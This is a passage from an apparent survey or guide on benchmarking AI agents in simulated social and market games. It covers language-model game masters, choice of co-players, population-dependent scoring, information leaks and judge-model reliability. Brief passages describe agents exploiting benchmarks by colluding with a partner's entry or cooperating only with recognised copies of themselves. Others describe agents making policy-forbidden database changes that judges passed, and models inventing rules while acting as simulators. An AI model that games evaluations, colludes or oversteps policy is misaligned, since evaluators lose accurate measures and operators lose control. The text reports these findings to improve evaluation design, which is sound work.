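Accuracy recovers a little in the last row because some large updates repeat one simple change, such as blocking out ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Accuracy declined similarly in a separate set of 1,300 cases, with 100 at each number of changes. Letting the models reason before answering did not help much, and they still got only 19 to 25 per cent of the state-changing cases right.

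Maeve's sale changes four values. Moving apples between two merchants is easier than much of what these systems do, so a game master might fail less often than the table suggests. But Liu and colleagues gave each model the full current state and the relevant code, while a game master that works from a transcript has to reconstruct the state first.

Config match is also strict. One wrong value fails the whole case, so scores inevitably fall somewhat as the number of changes grows. In the larger set, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81 per cent of single changes right. If its errors were independent, it would get 66 per cent of the two-change cases and 35 per cent of the five-change cases right. It actually got 39 and 5 per cent, so actions with many effects must be harder in other ways too. Some of the difficulty is unfair to the models. Between 23 and 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes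 involved a value that only running the code could reveal, such as the exact time. In one log-in case, Qwen 3.5 identified all five changes but failed because its guess at the time was 34 seconds out. A benchmark can avoid this problem by using code to keep the time.

Four of the seven models wrote exactly the right feedback in 73 to 90 per cent of the five-change cases where they got the state wrong, so an agent reading that feedback would have no reason to suspect an error in the state.

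The models also made up rules. In one case, a user submitted three valid wildlife sightings, all of which the real code accepts. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid.

A bigger model is not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters for this task, and it predicted 45.3 per cent of all new states correctly, against 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven large models. It is also cheaper to run, but it got only 2 per cent of the five-change cases right.

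### What a change of simulator does to agents' scores

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) examines how much the choice of simulator affects the agents under test. The benchmark has 382 tasks from 100 professional situations, including hospital triage, customs processing and fish farming. Companies and hospitals rarely open their systems to outside researchers, so a language model simulates the software. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up which rooms are free, the simulator writes the reply. Setting up a new workplace takes only a set of instructions, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on what each part of the state means. The simulator keeps track of changes only through the conversation so far, without a separate record. A judge model then checks the agent's actions against a list of requirements.

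Hu and colleagues ran eight agents under three simulators. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
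| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent under every simulator but by far the worst simulator, so a model that is good at a job evidently isn't necessarily good at simulating the workplace. Agents also didn't clearly benefit when their own model ran the simulation, since Qwen 3.5 Plus dropped from fourth place to sixth when it was also the simulator.

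Eight agents make 28 pairs, and the Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked 24 of them (85.7 per cent) in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable when the simulator is capable enough. In one of the four disagreements, Kimi beat MiniMax by 10.2 points under Gemini and lost to it by 2.3 under Qwen, although the paper describes all four as small gaps between middling agents. The GPT-5.2 simulator more than halved the average score but still preserved 21 of Gemini's 28 orderings and tied one more. Large differences between agents can still show up with a poor simulator, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the simulator follows its instructions.

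Hu and colleagues illustrate what went wrong with three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed under Gemini and failed under GPT-5.2:

- **Invented state.** In a hospital, the agent had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. The GPT-5.2 simulator invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of them.
- **Omitted entities.** The agent had to pass an urgent support ticket to a database specialist. The specialist was missing from the simulator's staff list, so the agent gave the ticket to a manager.
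- **Invented rules.** The agent had to process the return of a damaged battery product. The simulator compared the delivery date with the current date and refused, because more than 30 days had passed. The order record mentioned a 30-day window, but the task did not tell the simulator to enforce it.

They blame the simulator in all three cases and say that the agent used the same sequence of tools under both. The published logs are less clear-cut. The hospital instructions specified the vacated room, so the agent also made a mistake. In the ticket task, the agent asked for staff of tier 2 and above in the successful run but tier 3 and above in the failed one. The missing specialist was tier 2, so an accurate staff list would have left him out too. The refused return is the clearest example of a simulator error. When an agent's actions differ between two runs, it is hard to tell whether the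 agent or the simulator caused the result.

Hu and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors, which gives a rough idea of how much omissions can reduce task completion. Nine agents completed an average of 67.5 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. This fell to 62.6 per cent when the simulator occasionally returned an obvious error, such as a timeout, and to 53.4 per cent when it silently left out data. In one task, the simulator returned records for only 2 of a building's 15 flats. Kimi K2.5 repeated the request, got the same two records, treated the other flats as similar and wrongly concluded that the building met its lender's requirements.

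OccuBench's developers used only Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator when they checked that the tasks could be solved. Some tasks may have become impossible under GPT-5.2, so 29.3 per cent reflects both GPT-5.2's errors and how well the tasks fit the simulator used to create them. Each run also had only one agent calling tools, whereas a game master for Fruitville has to settle conflicting actions and remember who overheard what, which gives it more chances to go wrong. It would probably make the same kinds of error, but that is an inference, and OccuBench does not estimate how common they would be.

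### Testing a game master before use

The clearest way to test the game master is without agents. A designer writes a fixed sequence of actions, works out the correct state after each one, and sends the sequence to the game master several times. Because the actions never vary, any departure from the correct state is the game master's error. This avoids the uncertainty over the hospital and ticket tasks.

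For a fruit market, the sequence should include ordinary sales, a buyer who offers more coins than she has, a merchant who tries to sell the same apples twice, and someone who accepts an offer after the seller has withdrawn it. It should also include some idle chat that should change nothing, but not too much, since models in EnvSimBench were almost perfect when nothing changed. Legal actions that the game master refuses should be counted separately from illegal ones that it allows, because a wrongly refused sale can cost a merchant money she earned, while a wrongly allowed one can pay her for apples she doesn't have.

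After each turn, the game master should write out its ledger in a fixed format so that a program can compare it with the correct one. Even a simple check of the totals would catch many errors, such as the forgotten step in Maeve's sale, which raises the number of apples in the market from six to ten. It would miss a payment to the wrong merchant, so a full comparison is better. The narration needs its own check because it can be right when the ledger is wrong. Similar wording is a poor guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues describe an online shopping case in which a predicted page can closely resemble the real one but lack the product that the agent needs.

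It helps to run the sequence once with the correct state restored before every turn, to measure how often the game master makes a new mistake, and once with mistakes carried over, to measure how far a whole run drifts. If each turn has an independent 2 per cent chance of an error, only about 67 per cent of 20-turn runs will be error-free ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). The same checks should stay on during the real evaluation, with errors counted for each agent. A game master that makes more errors when one candidate gives long speeches will bias the ranking, even if its overall error rate looks acceptable.

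The last test is to swap the model behind the game master and repeat the evaluation, starting with a scripted player that makes moves already shown to succeed. If the scripted player fails, the scenario may no longer be solvable under the new model, and agents' scores on it mean little until someone finds out why. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend rechecking solvability after changing the simulator. If the ranking of two agents then reverses between the two game masters, the benchmark has not established which agent is better.

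Agreement between game masters is only limited evidence that they are right, because different models can make the same mistake, as three did with the wildlife sightings. A designer who cannot write the whole scenario in code can still code the part that handles money and goods, and use it to check every model.

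## Choosing the other players

Even when the game master makes no mistakes, an agent's score depends on who else is in the scenario. As a toy example, suppose that agents A and B sell apples to buyers who either pay what they owe (cooperators) or don't (defectors). Agent A hands over 3 coins' worth of apples and trusts the buyer to pay later, so it earns 3 coins from a cooperator and nothing from a defector. Agent B sells 2 coins' worth and asks for half the money first, so it earns 2 coins from a cooperator and 1 from a defector. If $c$ is the share of buyers who cooperate, the average earnings per sale are

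$$A: \; 3c \qquad\qquad B: \; 2c + (1 - c) = 1 + c$$

| Share of buyers who cooperate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The ranking reverses when cooperators make up more than half the population, even though neither agent changes its behavior. In a *mixed-motive* setting, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, a score therefore depends on both the agent and the population it plays with. A leaderboard that lists A at 2.25 and B at 1.75 is incomplete unless it also describes the buyers.

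### Scripts, language models, copies and strangers

The other players can be scripted players, "frozen" language models that stay the same throughout the evaluation, copies of the focal agent (*self-play*), or other agents under test (*cross-play*). *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts, self-play and mixed groups in a single game. Six players start with 40 units each and make ten payments of 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys what they have left with probability $p$. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units, which is worth paying only if $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.1$, each player keeps an average of 36 units if nobody pays, compared with 20 if they split the target equally.

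In self-play, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, including the low levels where this made the whole group poorer. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. Testing only at high risk would not have revealed this, because an agent that weighs the risk and an agent that always pays 2 units behave identically there.

When the other five players follow a script, the sixth player's best response can be computed. Huynh and colleagues did this by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten payments. If the partners never pay, the target is out of reach, and if they always pay 4 units, they meet it without help. In both cases, the sixth player does best by paying nothing. If the partners always pay 2 units, they raise 100 in total, and the sixth player's 20 units decide whether the group meets the target. Every model paid something when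 paying nothing was the best response, and two kept paying after the outcome was settled. These payments helped nobody, so generosity cannot explain them. The prompt hinted twice at an equal split, which may be part of the reason.

Scripts are harder to write for conversations. A scripted buyer that can process only prices cannot respond to an offer to mend her cart. One compromise is to have code choose the buyer's price and a language model put it into words, though the wording may influence the focal agent in ways that vary from run to run.

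Frozen language models can respond to any input, and a designer can give them different personalities. *CollabBench* (2026), a benchmark of cooperative games, does this with profiles based on the Big Five personality traits. It reports that varied partners raised the number of steps in a household task by 9.3 per cent and lowered scores in a cooking game by 23.1 per cent, compared with uniform ones. Testing an agent only with efficient, agreeable partners would therefore overstate its ability. But these partners are language models acting out personalities, so a benchmark has to check that they behave as their profiles describe.

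Self-play can also make agents look better than they are. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Programs trained specially for Hanabi score about 24 out of 25 in two-player games with copies of themselves, but do much worse with unfamiliar partners because they have learnt private conventions. General language models seem less prone to this. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between.

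That pattern comes from one pair of models, and it doesn't always hold. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models solve a maze by talking, with each model seeing about half of the map. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Speaking order also mattered. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer way of describing the maze. Evaluators running a cross-play test should therefore try each pairing in both orders, and they cannot predict a mixed team's score from how each model does alone or with its copies.

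| Co-players | Repeatability | Realism | How an agent might exploit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Very high: the same rule applies in every run | Low, especially in conversation | Learn the rule, for example by free-riding on workers who always strike |
| Frozen language models | Moderate: replies vary, but averages can be stable while the model is available | Higher, though their habits may not match those of people or newer models | Find arguments or phrases that sway one particular model |
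| Copies of the focal agent | Moderate: no outside model is needed, but every candidate faces a different population | Low, unless deployed agents will mostly meet their own copies | Recognise copies and cooperate only with them |
| Other agents under test | Low, unless the organiser keeps every entrant | High if the entrants resemble the agents met in deployment | Collude with a partner's entry |

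A benchmark can use scripted players to find out why an agent fails and frozen language models for the main comparison, then use cross-play to check whether the ranking holds with unfamiliar players. Self-play is easy to run and useful for finding bugs, but an agent that does well only in self-play has shown little more than that it can coordinate with copies of itself.

### In the majority and in the minority

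The Concordia Contest varied both how many players were copies of the focal agent and who the other players were. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent are the majority. Smith and colleagues use this mode to test whether cooperation stays stable when the few other players cooperate, and whether the focal agents can keep cooperating without letting the others take advantage when they don't.

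In visitor mode, the focal agent joins a majority that already has its own customs. When that majority cooperates, the scenario tests whether the agent can recognise those customs and adapt to them. An agent's own habits may be cooperative and still not fit. For example, if a group of friends always goes to whichever pub someone names first, a visitor who insists on a vote may make everyone late.

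The two modes also give an agent different amounts of control over the result. The one-day strike described earlier needs at least three of the five workers to succeed. A visitor among four workers who never strike cannot win the strike, so it earns 1 coin by working or nothing by striking. In resident mode, four copies of an agent that always strikes win without the fifth worker and earn 3 coins each. That agent scores 0 as a visitor and 3 as a resident, and reporting only the average of 1.5 would hide the difference. Resident mode also includes a good deal of self-play, so entries that looked for their own clones, such as *Secret AIgent*, had the most to gain there.

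Resident and visitor modes are only two of the possible mixtures of players. Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of their five models, giving one model between one and five of the six seats and the other model the rest. A single partner that stopped contributing in the last round often caused a group of exact fair-share players to fail. If five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, the total is 118, which is short of the 120 target. A group that had been contributing more than its fair share could absorb the same shortfall. When a game has a threshold like this, changing one player can turn success into failure, so it is worth testing several mixtures.

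The contest's final evaluation also mixed its sources of co-players. Some populations came from the organisers, who had kept them secret, and others included the five entries that had done best against those secret players. The leading entries then played each other in a cross-play round that decided the winner. This prevented teams from preparing for particular opponents, but it made the result depend on which entries reached the final. If a team that specialised in exploiting trusting partners had narrowly failed to qualify, a more trusting agent might have won.

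### Three ways to average over a population

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* that every score in such games depends on the population of players, and they report three measures based on different assumptions about that population. They tested six model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four *social dilemmas*, games in which individual gain conflicts with group gain: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices.

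They ran each game on its own and with several *cooperation mechanisms*, which are additions to the rules that can make it in a player's own interest to cooperate. They prompted every model to maximise its own points. The next table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds | All six set-ups equally common | After the population adapts |
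|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change each round, but players see a partner's recent actions | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, detailed | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party act for them, under rules published in advance | 0.70 | 1.00 |
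| Contract | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The repetition and reputation rows both cover mechanisms that let players respond to past behaviour, but models cooperated far less under reputation, where the partner changed every round. Pairing an agent with one co-player for a whole run therefore tests something easier than cooperation among strangers.

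**Mean payoff.** Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up of the six set-ups three times. There are 36 match-ups in a two-player game and 216 in a three-player game. A model's mean is its average payoff over all of its match-ups, which is the payoff it could expect in a population where all six set-ups are equally common. They may not be equally common outside the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, makes up a third of this population because two of the six set-ups use it.

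**Payoff after replicator dynamics.** Replicator dynamics is a method from evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies become more common. Here it stands for users switching to models that earn more. The models themselves learn nothing, and only their shares of the population change:

1. Start with an equal share $x_i$ for each model $i$.
2. Use the match-up results to work out $f_i(x)$, model $i$'s average payoff in the current population.
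3. Increase the shares of models with above-average payoffs and reduce the others, using the rule below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, then report what each model would earn in the final population.

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_i \, e^{0.1 f_i(x)}}{\sum_j x_j \, e^{0.1 f_j(x)}}$$

If two models each make up half the population and earn 2 and 1 points, one step raises the higher earner's share from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Over the whole run, a steady lead of only 0.05 points would make one of two models about 148 times as common as the other. With three repeats per match-up, luck could easily produce a lead of that size, and Tewolde and colleagues themselves rely more on combined results than on individual match-ups.

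A model's rank can change sharply as the population adapts. In one example, the models played the public goods game with contracts. Each of three players can contribute to a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. Qwen3-30B was second-best when all the models were equally common and second-worst once the population had adapted. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B became less common as the population adapted.

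The example is more dramatic than the averages over all three repeats, in which Qwen3-30B started with the highest mean, 1.78, and ended third with 1.47. Everyone earns 1.5 when all three players contribute and no money changes hands, so an average of 1.78 has to come at other players' expense and cannot last if those players disappear from the population.

Models that earned little by exploiting others could also gain as the population adapted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts, which lowered its mean payoff across the four games to 0.56. Its payoff rose to 0.80 as models that occasionally defected became less common.

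**Deviation ratings.** *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure designed for pools that contain several near-copies of one agent. Copies distort a plain average and can change which agent ranks first. In the apple market, A and B tie at 1.5 coins if the test has one cooperative buyer and one defector. Adding a copy of the cooperator puts A ahead, by 2 coins to 1.67, while adding a copy of the defector puts B ahead, by 1.33 to 1. Deviation ratings are *clone-invariant*, meaning that adding an exact copy of an agent doesn't change them.

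Deviation ratings treat the choice of agent as a game in itself, in which each player picks an agent to play on its behalf. Let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over the combinations of agents that the players might pick. The *deviation gain* of an agent is how much a player would gain on average by ignoring $\sigma$ and always picking that agent:

$$\delta_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\,\big]$$

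Here $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, $a$ is the combination that $\sigma$ produces, $a'_p$ is the agent that player $p$ switches to, and $a_{-p}$ is what the others pick. If no gain is above zero, nobody has a reason to switch, and $\sigma$ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Many distributions can satisfy this condition, so the method picks out the most stable:

1. Find the $\sigma$ that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
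2. Record that gain as the rating of every agent that reaches it, and fix those ratings.
3. Repeat for the remaining agents until all have a rating.

The highest possible rating is 0, and a lower rating means that a player would lose more by switching to that agent. For example, one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma might have two agents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The only stable outcome is for both players to pick the defector. A player who "switches" to the defector gains nothing, so the defector's rating is 0. A player who switches to the cooperator loses a point, so the cooperator's rating is −1. Adding a second copy of the cooperator changes neither rating, but it raises the defector's mean payoff from 2 to 2.33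 and the cooperator's from 1 to 1.33.

This example also shows that a high deviation rating doesn't indicate cooperation. The same is true of the other two measures when the rules reward defection. In the four games without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it came last on all three measures.

Replicator dynamics also depends on assumptions about who competes with whom. Huynh and colleagues used a related process in which agents copy others that earn more. It favoured the model that contributed least when the population was six agents, all playing in one group. When 30 agents were mixed at random among many groups and the risk was moderate or high, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

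The 118-unit table shows why. If the risk is 0.9, the five players who paid 20 units can expect to keep 2 each, while the one who paid 18 can expect to keep 2.2. The low payer does better than everyone else at its table, but players at a table where all six paid 20 keep 20 each, and in a larger population some of the agents worth copying are at such tables. The population after adaptation therefore depends on how large the population is and how its members meet, and a benchmark's designers should state what they assumed about both.

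### Giving each player private information

Bargaining is hard partly because neither side knows what the other would accept. Maeve's apples cost her 1 coin each and Linnea can resell them for 2, so any price in between benefits both. If one language model writes both parts and has both numbers, it can go straight to a price of 1.5. The dialogue may read well even though neither character had to work out what the other would accept.

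*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B to compare three ways of simulating conversations in Sotopia, a collection of 90 social scenarios with 40 characters. In *script* mode, one model was given every character's goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In *agents* mode, each character had its own model, which was given only that character's goals and secrets. In *mindreaders* mode, each character had its own model, but every model was also given the other characters' goals and secrets. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

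In script mode, one model writes the whole conversation, knowing both characters' private information. In agents mode, a separate agent plays each character without seeing the other's private information, and in mindreaders mode the agents can see it. Script and mindreaders modes both scored significantly higher than agents mode. In a bargaining task, 94 per cent of conversations ended in a sale in script mode, against 30 per cent in agents mode. Some bargains ought to fail, so 30 per cent isn't necessarily too low, but a model that closes nearly every sale is not much use for testing negotiation. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The friend's name first came up 39 per cent of the way through the conversation in agents mode, but only 13 per cent of the way through in script mode, because the model already knew the answer and had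 one character mention the right person.

Mindreaders mode, in which each agent can see the other character's information, helps explain the gap. It matched script mode in the search for a mutual friend but not in bargaining, so having one model write both sides must also make agreement easier in some other way. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations and tested it in agents mode. It closed 93 per cent of sales but barely improved at finding mutual friends, so it had evidently picked up the scripts' agreeable style without learning how to find things out.

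GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The maze experiment by Davidson and colleagues makes a similar comparison with 32 newer models, though it is not a replication. Each model either saw the whole map, held both halves of it separately, or split the two halves with a copy of itself. About a third of the models did worse with two half-maps than with a whole one. Nearly all did worse still when they had to talk to a copy, even though the copy had the same goal and no reason to hide anything. Good results from one model with all the information therefore don't show that separate agents can do as well.

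Keeping each agent's information private takes some care in the software. *Echoing* (2025), a study of conversations between agents, describes an environment where each agent has its own copy of the conversation, tools and goals, and only messages pass between them. Games with hidden roles need the same separation. In the nine-player version of Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), all the players hear the same public discussion, but a werewolf, a villager and a "seer" have different private evidence about who is lying. If the werewolves' names reach a villager's prompt, that villager no longer has to work out who they are.

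A game master run by a language model is a likely source of leaks, because it has access to everyone's secrets and writes what everyone reads. It might tell Linnea that "Maeve, who paid 1 coin per apple, looks worried". Researchers can check for leaks by giving each character a harmless, unusual secret, such as the name of a childhood goat, and searching the other characters' prompts for it. A plain text search will miss paraphrases, so someone should also read a sample of the observations. The check should exclude cases where characters reveal their own secrets.

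The designer should also publish what each player knew at the start. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that initial information or the rules for who interacts and when can dominate a simulation's results. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "simulation card" that records such details. They had to search the code of one well-known simulation to discover that an early version wrote its conversations in script mode.

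### When a co-player model disappears

Companies retire and update the models they host, so a benchmark can suddenly lose some of its players. CoopEval's results show how this could change a score. In its Prisoner's Dilemma without any mechanism, a model that always defects earns 1 point against another defector and about 2 against GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. Its average over the six possible opponents is 1.17 points, which is what GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored. If a newer model that always defects replaced GPT-4o, their scores would fall to 1.00 even if they made all the same choices.

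An unannounced change of model during a run can also affect the results. Davidson and colleagues swapped models partway through their maze conversations. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models that continued without it, because the message set out a clear way of describing the map. The later o3 joined the weaker models' conversation, the less it helped. If a hosting service switches to a backup model when it is busy, the log should therefore show which model wrote each message.

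Old scores still describe how agents did with the old population, but they aren't comparable with scores from the new one unless someone has measured the difference while both populations were available. The usual approach would be to run several reference agents with each population and see how their scores change.

When the other players change, subtracting the same amount from every old score is sometimes enough, but the apple market shows how this can fail. Suppose a defector replaces a cooperative buyer, and A's earnings from that buyer fall from 3 coins to 0 while B's fall by 1 coin. Someone who had retested only B would subtract 1 coin from everyone's old score, which would credit A with 2 coins it would not earn. If the reference agents' scores change by different amounts, the only fair solution is to run every agent again and start a new leaderboard.

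Models with downloadable weights, such as the contest's Gemma 2, make this problem less urgent because an organiser can store a copy. Scripts last even longer. But a population kept unchanged for years becomes a poor guide to the agents people currently use. A long-running benchmark therefore needs both a fixed set of co-players for comparing results over time and a current set that the organiser replaces on announced dates, with separate scores for each.

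## Scoring runs and ranking agents

Suppose Maeve sold Linnea four apples at 1.25 coins each during a run in Fruitville, and the ledger shows a gain of 1 coin for Maeve and 3 for Linnea. Code can compute Maeve's score from the ledger, giving her 1. Alternatively, a *judge model*, a language model that scores transcripts or outcomes, can read the conversation and rate how well she negotiated. It might give her 4 out of 5 for patience, or 2 out of 5 because Linnea got three quarters of the gain.

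The right scoring method depends on the claim. Payoffs in the ledger can show whether agent A earns more than agent B. No ledger records honesty, so a judge model may be the only affordable way to score whether A is more honest. Some claims can use both methods. To score promise-keeping, for example, a model can list the promises in a transcript and code can check each one against what the agent later did.

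### When the judge and the record disagree

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database with the correct one. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript without knowing the correct result. Over 2,160 conversations, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the database scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the database scoring failed.

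Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. When the sample was weighted to represent the full set, the database scoring matched their overall verdict in 76.6 per cent of cases and the judge in 49.6 per cent. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. A stronger judge passed six without the document and none with it, but with the document it also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

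The database scoring also made mistakes, wrongly marking the request as mishandled in about 11 per cent of conversations. Neither method did better than always answering "yes" when judging whether the agent had obeyed the policy. The two human labellers, Im and a colleague, also agreed least on that question, so policy compliance may be hard to judge from a conversation.

A judge that only reads transcripts also can't assess how an agent handles a situation that never arises. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assessed characters in a simulated family on 32 criteria, including how they handled conflict and whether they gave emotional support. When GPT-5.4 mini read logs of ordinary family life, it matched human labels 33 per cent of the time and identified 12 of 144 failures. The logs often contained no quarrel to assess. When the same model joined the family as a character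 and provoked the situations it needed, it matched the labels 70 per cent of the time and identified 87 failures.

An improvising judge may provoke one candidate harder than another, though, which is a drawback when ranking agents. A designer can avoid this by writing the provocation into the scenario, for example by having Linnea break a promise on the second day of every run.

### How other players' words affect a judge

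A judge reading the transcript of a social simulation also sees what the co-players said, which can change its rating of the focal agent. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had an agent answer a factual question, read six replies from invented peers, and answer again. The peers all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong one, or split evenly. Judges then rated the agent's second answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once alongside the peers' replies. Both ratings were of the same answer, so any systematic difference between them came from the judge.

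Their statistical model bases judge $j$'s rating of answer $i$ on the quantity

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_j$ is the judge's strictness and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers' replies. In that term, $d_i$ is 1 if all the peers were right, 0 if they split and −1 if all were wrong, so $\gamma_j$ measures how far the replies shift the judge.

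On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, $\gamma$ was 0.64 for Mistral 7B, which rated an answer higher when the peers were right and lower when they were wrong. $\gamma$ was negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, and almost zero for Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaging the judges' ratings would therefore hide shifts in opposite directions.

The peers changed the agents' answers as well. On the same questions, the average estimated probability that an answer supported the wrong claim rose from 14.2 per cent without peers to 32.6 per cent when all the peers were wrong. Both effects can occur in a benchmark. If Maeve's rating falls after a designer replaces polite buyers with rude ones, she may have bargained worse, or the judge may have reacted to the rudeness. Guerra and colleagues recommend rating the same answers with and without the peers' words and reporting each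 judge separately. Removing Linnea's lines from a negotiation could make Maeve's unintelligible, but a designer could replace them with a neutral summary of Linnea's offers. The experiment used short factual answers, so it does not show how large the effects would be in a negotiation.

The Concordia Contest's organisers also used a judge of this kind. Smith and colleagues had a language model rate agents on ten traits, such as fairness and empathy, and found that higher ratings correlated with higher returns. But the model based its ratings on logs that showed how the agents' interactions turned out, so successful agents may have seemed fairer partly because they had succeeded.

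### Agreement and correctness

Researchers often defend a judge model by showing that other judges agree with it. High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can share a mistake. Low agreement is still a warning. In the experiment with peers' replies, four judges that saw only the answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

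Davidson and colleagues checked agreement unusually carefully in their maze experiment. A language model reads each conversation and extracts the route that the two agents agreed on, and code then compares the route with the real maze. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations three times, the intraclass correlation for the scores was about 0.89. For the verdict of success or failure, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

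$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.87 for GPT-4.1's repeated grades and 0.77 for three different graders. The different graders disagreed about 29 per cent of the runs that the original grader had marked as successes, but only 5 per cent of its failures.

These are good figures, but the grading got some runs wrong. GPT-5 sometimes wrote coordinates in the form "r1c2", which the grading code did not recognise, and manual checks showed that its supposed failures were correct solutions. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore separately, which also broke the code and lowered their scores. Such errors matter for a ranking because they affect some agents more than others.

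Judge models can agree with each other without agreeing with human raters. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, two judge models ranked visual work similarly, with a correlation of 0.866 over 1,428 cases. The main judge's correlation with human raters on visual work was −0.259. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases, but it gives no reason to trust the judge on visual work. On text, the same judge's correlation with human raters was 0.790.

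The second study, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), concerns the question put to the judge. It re-scored a test in which agents received false information from teammates. The original judge had counted an agent as wrong even when it was only reporting what a teammate had claimed. Three new judges agreed well with one another about what each agent had itself asserted (kappas of 0.75 to 0.79), but much less with the original judge (0.36 to 0.41). In Fruitville, a judge that made the same mistake would count a merchant as lying for saying, "Rosalind told me these cost two coins."

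To test whether a judge scores correctly, a designer needs cases with known answers. Guerra and colleagues gave their judges answers known to be right and found that only 73.3 per cent received a 4 or 5. When the judges also had the answer key, the figure rose to 97.5 per cent. For a market benchmark, the designer could write transcripts with known outcomes, including a charming merchant who sells apples she doesn't own and a blunt one who deals fairly. If the judge scores the charming merchant higher, it should not be used to score honesty.

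### What the contest scored

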